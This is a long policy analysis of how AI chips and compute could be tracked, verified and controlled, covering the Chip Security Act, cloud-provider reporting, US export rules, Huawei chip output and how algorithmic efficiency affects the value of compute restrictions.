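The United States is close to making chip security mechanisms mandatory, at least for exports. Cotton's bill, the Chip Security Act, covers chips above the speed limits in the export rules, so it applies to AMD or Cerebras as much as to Nvidia. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands in one (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

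The mechanism need not be in the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft offers three options: inspections, company statements and, the toughest, location checks by signal. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text asks for "periodic" inspections, and that an owner who knows the date can bring missing chips back or hide extra ones. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

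The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

The bill then moved quickly. In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two other chip bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The text requires businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip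 restrictions* (2026), and it also includes the other two bills. Congress had not yet voted by 9 December, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) forecast that it would pass the measures within days. Nvidia had helped to get a different chip measure removed from the previous year's defence bill.

If the final law keeps the one-year deadline and takes effect in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to set the requirement. CSET advises the department to let companies try different methods before it chooses between them. CSET also wants one body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales. Such a body is needed more as the number of designers grows, because a chip's second or third owner may never have dealt with the company that made it. The Bureau of Industry and Security may struggle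 to do this itself, since its resources are "extremely constrained", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The law would be much less useful for an international agreement. In the March version, the requirement applies only to chips abroad, so it would give China no information about those in American data centres. It would not cover Huawei's chips either.

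### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia is also acting on its own. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not say at first whether the software could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

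The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will begin, according to Voltgrid News. Those GPUs are about 1.5 per cent of the 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by October 2025, and Nvidia has sold many more since. A neocloud that wants to avoid the software can buy from another designer. Nvidia can enforce the rule more easily than most designers because it can refuse to sell future chips to a customer that breaks it, a threat that a start-up with one or two large customers could hardly make.

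### Checks that need no help from the designer

Verifiers can learn a good deal without special features in the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, describes six layers of verification. One is on the chip, and the other five use equipment outside it or rely on people.

Inspection is the simplest way to track chips. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and 1 per cent are missing, an inspector who checks 300 serial numbers at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works for any designer's chips, but it only detects missing ones, so inspectors also have to look for undeclared chips.

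Monitoring power use is less precise. The feasibility study rates electricity monitoring as ready for finding large clusters, and infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared site. But electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for such monitoring. Small training runs are also easy to miss. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

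Power readings are harder to interpret when clusters use different kinds of chips. A 25-megawatt cluster can hold about 20,000 H100s. A cluster drawing the same power would be equivalent to 40,000 H100s if its chips did twice as much computing per watt, or 10,000 if they did half as much. An inspector has to know which chips are inside to tell these cases apart.

To learn what the chips are doing, verifiers could attach network taps, which copy the data that passes between servers. They would rerun a small part of the work the owner had declared and compare the result with the copy. Analog sensors, such as ones on the power supply, would give a separate estimate of how much computing the chips had done. An owner who declared only half the computing would have to explain why the chips used more electricity than the declared work needed.

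New chip designers make it harder to verify work by rerunning it. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a verifier would probably need chips of each design to closely match the original results. The chips would have to be in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry a model's answers to users but not the far larger amount of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Technicians could set this up with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

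Nearly all these methods require access to the building, so they depend on the host government's cooperation rather than the designer's. Satellite images and whistle-blowers are the main exceptions. If a government agrees, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once, years before most of the built-in features are ready.

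## Cloud providers as a point of control

Inspectors could start with five American hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Ownership did not spread as new chip designers appeared, largely because the most successful of them, Google, kept its chips. The five companies own about 60 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia chips, but Google and Amazon have owned nearly all the chips they designed.

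### Who owns the chips

Most companies do not say how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI divides its estimates of each designer's sales among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with the buyers' capital spending. For example, when it kept Meta's share of Nvidia's sales at 11 per cent, its estimates showed chips becoming a smaller part of Meta's spending in 2025. That seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent.

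Epoch AI's data probably overstate the increase from 63 to 71 per cent, because they leave out the oldest custom chips, and the earlier figure therefore misses some that the five owned. Their share may also have stopped rising. Nvidia's sales grew faster among its other customers in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and Google's sales of TPUs to companies such as Anthropic will reduce Google's share once Epoch AI counts them.

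The table combines several of Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, when chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and for other owners, are what remains after subtracting the rest.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 | 34 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12 |
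| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.0 | 5 |
| CoreWeave | 0.9 | 4 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.6 | 3 |
| Other owners | 3.3 | 17 |

Akimitsu instead measures cloud revenue, of which the top three companies have 63 per cent, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 1,410. These figures cover every kind of cloud service, including storage and databases that need no AI chips. They also count only sales to others, so they leave out the chips Meta uses for its own apps and Google uses for its own models. The 63 per cent matches Epoch AI's figure for early 2024 only by coincidence.

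Ownership of computing power is much less concentrated than chip design. The ownership shares in the table give a concentration index of about 1,200 if Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own equal amounts, and somewhat more if they do not, compared with about 4,800 for chip design in late 2025. A rule binding Nvidia and Google would have covered 87 per cent of new computing power, whereas a rule for owners would have to bind five companies to cover 71 per cent of the existing stock.

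### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing which posts people see on social media.

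OpenAI and Anthropic thus accounted for about 48 per cent of the compute these five laboratories used. Separate companies run the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use for this and could check what the two developers do with them. The other three laboratories mostly use chips owned by their parent companies.

### From sign-up to a report

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help regulate AI by securing models against theft, keeping records of who uses their chips, verifying what large customers are doing and cutting off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work when they identify clients and question suspicious payments, and far fewer companies can host a frontier model than can open a bank account.

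Suppose a law requires a report on every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A customer wants to rent 50,000 H100s for 60 days, which would cost $144 million at $2 per chip per hour. The check could go as follows:

1. The customer gives its legal name, its owners and the country where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The provider compares these with company registers and sanctions lists. It can skip this step for people who rent only a few chips.
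2. The customer declares what it will use the chips for. If it plans a run above the threshold, the provider asks for proof that it has told the government.
3. During the run, the provider looks at data it already collects for billing and maintenance. Training usually keeps all the chips busy together for weeks, while a model that serves the public gets busier and quieter with its users.
4. The provider estimates the total. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days.
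5. The provider compares this with the declaration. If the customer had claimed to be training several small models, the provider would ask for evidence, report any discrepancy and, if necessary, suspend the account.

Heim and colleagues judged most of this feasible with the technology of 2024. Keeping records and closing accounts were the easiest parts, because providers already do both. But without seeing a customer's code or data, a provider cannot tell which data the customer trains on or whether the customer has tested the model for dangerous abilities. New chip designs cause little difficulty here, since a provider knows how fast its own chips are.

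A customer could evade the check by splitting a run between two cloud providers. If each provider supplied 25,000 chips, it would see only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Providers would therefore have to report smaller runs too, in a common format, so that a regulator could add them up.

Heim and colleagues consider this approach more precise than an export ban. A provider can stop one customer's work without affecting others, and it can restore access later. A government cannot easily get back a chip that has been exported.

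### What the United States requires

President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rule was final. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the scheme to American customers. The US government has since concentrated on Chinese customers.

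For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

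The rule of November 2026 goes much further. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit equals about 760 H100s. A data centre that exceeds the limit after receiving the chips also needs a licence. Data centres already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

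Morrison Foerster explains that the limit covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones that work as a unit. A Chinese developer might therefore rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. In about five months, even 760 H100s could do as much computing as went into DeepSeek-R1.

Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). They may also have to find out what customers are doing, because the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The same chips can run a recommendation system one week and train a language model the next, so this exemption depends on the kind of checking that Heim and colleagues proposed. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and new licence requirements, according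 to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The United States also requires some buyers in China to check their own customers. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), a company that receives licensed chips such as the H200 must prevent unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the checks should catch customers with ties to foreign militaries. A Chinese cloud provider would therefore have to enforce American policy against Chinese customers, and American officials would find it hard to tell whether it was doing so.

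European rules put most of the burden on AI developers, through the EU's AI Act, rather than on cloud providers. A separate energy rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power use and data traffic. Since 500 kilowatts can power about 400 H100s, these reports could help a regulator find large sites, but they do not identify the customers.

### Companies that would police themselves

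Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains its own models. If its cloud division reported on Google DeepMind, both would answer to the same chief executive. Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its work internal, but applying the rules would not ensure that its reports on itself were reliable.

A regulator could check Google's count of its TPUs against Broadcom's records, and the computing work Google declares against the electricity its data centres use. These comparisons could reveal missing chips or false totals, but only an outside audit of the work itself could show that Google had mislabelled a training run.

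A separate provider may also be reluctant to act. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and Oracle would lose a great deal by cutting it off. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity from xAI, one of its competitors. That income gives xAI a reason to overlook a violation by Anthropic, though as a competitor it also has a reason to report one. xAI could also use any detailed records it kept to learn how much computing Anthropic uses for its next model. A regulator could reduce that risk by having providers send sensitive figures directly to a protected office, but the providers would still collect them.

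Chip designers are also becoming cloud providers. Cerebras now earns most of its revenue from cloud and other services, but a rule written for the five hyperscalers would not cover it. Basing the rule on how much computing power a company rents out would include Cerebras without naming it.

### Smaller clouds and state projects

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, cites an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds combined in the United States and Europe. There are dozens of others, and a small provider has fewer staff to check customers and more to lose by turning one away.

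Some of these companies may not have the chips they claim. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, and its data centres allegedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is also suspected of renting American chips to Chinese companies. Customer checks could help with the rentals, but finding missing chips requires sales records and inspections.

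Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took chips equivalent to 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian clouds. The ownership table includes these chips under "other owners". At the high end of the range, they would make up almost half of that row.

State-backed projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", are another growing group of chip buyers. Nvidia says they brought in 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies own many of these clusters, and national law can require those companies to report. A government that runs a cluster for its own armed forces has no outside provider to report on it, and probably would not want one.

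Chinese cloud providers operating abroad are easier to restrict, at least while they want American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still applies to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever their data centres are. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* adds that data centres may keep using chips they received without a licence until the Bureau tells them otherwise.

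### A smaller share of a larger total

Although the hyperscalers' share has risen, other owners' computing power more than doubled in 2025. At the end of the year, owners outside the five largest held 29 per cent of the world's total, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. The total had tripled during the year, from about 6.7 million. Even if these owners had held 37 per cent at the start of 2025, as they did in early 2024, they would have had only about 2.5 million.

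If the total triples again and the share outside the five stays at 29 per cent, the amount outside them will reach about 17 million. Keeping it at 5.8 million would require the five to raise their share to about 90 per cent. A regulator who watched only the percentage could miss this growth, which matters because a training run needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of world supply.

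### What the cloud can replace

A government that wants to regulate developers on its own territory can use cloud providers to do much of what control over chip supply would do. Cloud providers can identify a customer, measure a training run and stop it, whether the chips come from Nvidia, Google or a start-up. Companies that run their own chips would need outside auditors, which the government could require by law. The government would still need sales or factory records to make sure it had found every large owner of chips.

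Cloud rules are a much weaker substitute when a government wants to restrain developers abroad. A provider can refuse to rent to a Chinese company but cannot stop it from buying chips elsewhere. The United States can set conditions for a data centre in Malaysia mainly because the owner wants American chips. The November 2026 rule works by licensing those chips. If the owner could equip the data centre entirely with accelerators from an independent supply chain, they would not need an American licence, and only the Malaysian government could require them to check their customers.

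## How much compute outside the controls would matter

A rival supply chain that made 3 per cent as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would have a small share of the market, but it would produce the equivalent of 690,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about that much computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. Whether that much computing power matters depends on what a government is trying to achieve.

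### One training run on Huawei's chips

An Ascend 910C can perform about 8 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. Suppose a Chinese developer links 100,000 of them, gets 30 per cent of their peak speed and trains one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

The table shows how soon the run would pass some well-known marks.

| Mark | Operations | Time to reach it |
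|---|---|---|
| Training limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty | 10²⁴ | 12 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 days |
| EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 5 days |
| Reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order | 10²⁶ | 48 days |

The 100,000 chips have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s. That is 9 per cent of the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, but 0.35 per cent of what it expects Nvidia to produce.

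Because the 910C relies on foreign memory, a stricter test counts only Huawei chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. These are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s in 2026. On the same assumptions, one developer with all of these chips could perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

The 30 per cent is optimistic for a developer new to Huawei's software, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 suggests. But a developer that managed only 15 per cent would still reach 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days.

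That would be a large run even for a leading American company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would have fallen below Biden's threshold. The largest may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, supposes 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5 (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

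Matching the number of operations does not ensure an equally good model, because Anthropic may get more out of each operation.

### How better algorithms make up for missing chips

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program for recognising objects in photographs, took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) collected estimates from other fields of computing, where better algorithms often had the same effect as doubling the hardware every one to two years.

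Language models have probably improved faster. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate of a threefold gain per year, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a roughly sixfold gain per year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

To compare models from different years, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, choosing the numbers so that the difference between them best predicted the scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because many models share some tests, the method can also compare two models that share none. They then estimated how much less computing later models needed to reach the same capability. The estimate is uncertain. A more direct check gave efficiency gains of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but Ho and colleagues consider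 that check unreliable.

These gains let a developer with few chips reach today's best results later. If it has a share *s* of the leader's compute and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, it needs ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(*g*) years. With 3 per cent of the compute and sixfold yearly gains, that is 3.51 ÷ 1.79, or about two years. The table gives the time for other cases, including the fastest rate Barnett cites.

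| Efficiency gain per year | 10% of leader's compute | 3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The calculation assumes that the smaller developer learns each new method as soon as the leader does, which companies try to prevent. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If every method reached the smaller developer six months late, it would need two and a half years instead of two. If it had to find all its own methods and only doubled its efficiency each year, it would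 need five years.

New methods may also help small developers less. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. If a smaller developer got fourfold gains while the leader got sixfold ones, it too would need about two and a half years.

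The wait would be shorter, about 17 months, for a developer that doubled its own compute every year. Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate, which would shorten the wait too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a calculation by METR that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did in 2022–2025. The rise in their scores on tests of ability has not accelerated as much.

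### What the leader does with the rest of its compute

The leader will have advanced by the time the smaller developer reaches today's frontier. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the leader keeps up that pace for two years and also improves its efficiency sixfold each year, it will have the equivalent of 576 times its present compute (4² × 6²). If the smaller developer's compute grows just as fast, staying at 3 per cent of the leader's, the smaller developer will remain about 13 months behind.

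Training a finished model also takes only a small part of a leading company's compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100 per hour and 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so the quarter's spending could have paid for around 70 such runs.

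Much of the rest goes to experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which a company uses 66 per cent of its compute for research to make its models more capable. A developer with 3 per cent of the leader's compute can run only 3 per cent as many experiments of the same size, so it is likely to find fewer new methods. Kaplan, whose figures show how little compute some frontier models need, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

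Compute also limits how many people and AI agents can use a model at once. If one H100 could run five agents (an invented figure), 80,000 H100s would run 400,000 agents, while the 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would run 8.5 million. This limit matters more as AI does a growing share of research and paid work. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company with few chips therefore has to turn customers away or do less research. It also earns less money to buy more chips. By contrast, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

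But a rival with far less compute than the leader could still do a great deal of harm with 400,000 agents, for example by having them search for security flaws in software.

### Why Chinese models are so close

The best Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than China's share of the world's chips would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models that anyone can download with the best closed models, which can't be downloaded. For each downloadable model, he looked for the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

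If compute and shared methods explained the whole gap, Moonshot would need about 45 per cent of the leader's compute to be only 93 days behind. This assumes that efficiency improves sixfold a year and the number of chips grows fourfold a year for both companies. Moonshot is unlikely to have that much compute. By the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together had officially bought the equivalent of about a million H100s, fewer than OpenAI alone was using.

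One reason is probably that a single training run does not need all of a leading company's chips. About 39,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 30 per cent of their peak speed. A company with that many chips could match the compute used to train most 2026 Claude models, though it would have few chips left for experiments and customers.

Chinese developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This lets them copy some abilities without repeating the research behind them. It works only while a better model exists to copy, so it helps them stay close to the leading developers but not overtake them.

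The tests may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Developers can train models to do well on familiar kinds of test, and American companies have stronger unreleased models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind in computer security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

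Amazon's Ergo is another reason not to attribute the gap to chips alone. Ergo was the leading American downloadable model in Raschka's comparison but was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon owns far more AI chips than Moonshot could have bought, although it may have chosen to use little of that compute for Ergo.

The narrow gap between Chinese and American models suggests that American controls have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. It does not show that those developers could stay close using only Chinese chips, because they also buy, smuggle and rent Nvidia's. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be much better evidence that they could.

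### How much each policy can tolerate

**Keeping a lead.** A government that wants to stay ahead can accept a rival with a few per cent of its compute, provided that its own developers keep their methods secret. The rival will run fewer experiments and agents and serve fewer customers. But cutting the rival's compute gains less time than one might expect from the size of the cut. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, halving the rival's compute delays it by about four and a half months, and cutting its compute to a tenth delays it by about 15 months. Better security at the leading companies could gain as much time if it kept important methods from spreading.

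If the goal is to prevent any dangerous training run, the rival's share of compute is almost irrelevant. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations to train, 39,000 H100s could do it in 100 days, and sixfold efficiency gains would reduce that number to 6,500 within a year. China already has far more. If it took 10²⁸ operations, the same run would require 3.9 million H100s. Export controls could then keep the model out of China's reach, but after a year of sixfold gains the number would be 650,000, less than Huawei's expected output for 2026. Chip controls can hold back terrorist groups and small states for longer, unless a developer publishes the finished model. People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, don't need the chips that were used to train it.

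**Verifying an agreement.** Inspectors can tolerate millions of Chinese chips if they know where the chips are and what they are used for. The concern is hidden chips, because a small percentage error can conceal a lot of computing. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every use of their chips, and think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all its compute, a company as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025 could hide the equivalent of 102,000 H100s, more than the Chinese developer used in the training example.

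LessWrong user backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Even if they require a lot now, monitoring has to reach smaller clusters as algorithms improve, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, but thinks it would only be "difficult" to find chips again after losing track of them.

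An agreement could instead limit what models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. He would combine tests of finished models with other metrics, such as the share of a company's research done by AI, and let independent evaluators into the companies. Those measures could supplement limits on compute, but they cannot reveal a project that a government keeps secret.

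Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running for a year at 30 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of 16 performs about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, far too few to train a model that now takes 10²⁶. If better training methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, and worked as well on small clusters, a year on that cluster would be enough in less than four years. Their treaty also restricts research for this reason. If the restrictions held the gains to 1.5 times a year (an invented figure), it would take about 16 years for the cluster to be enough.
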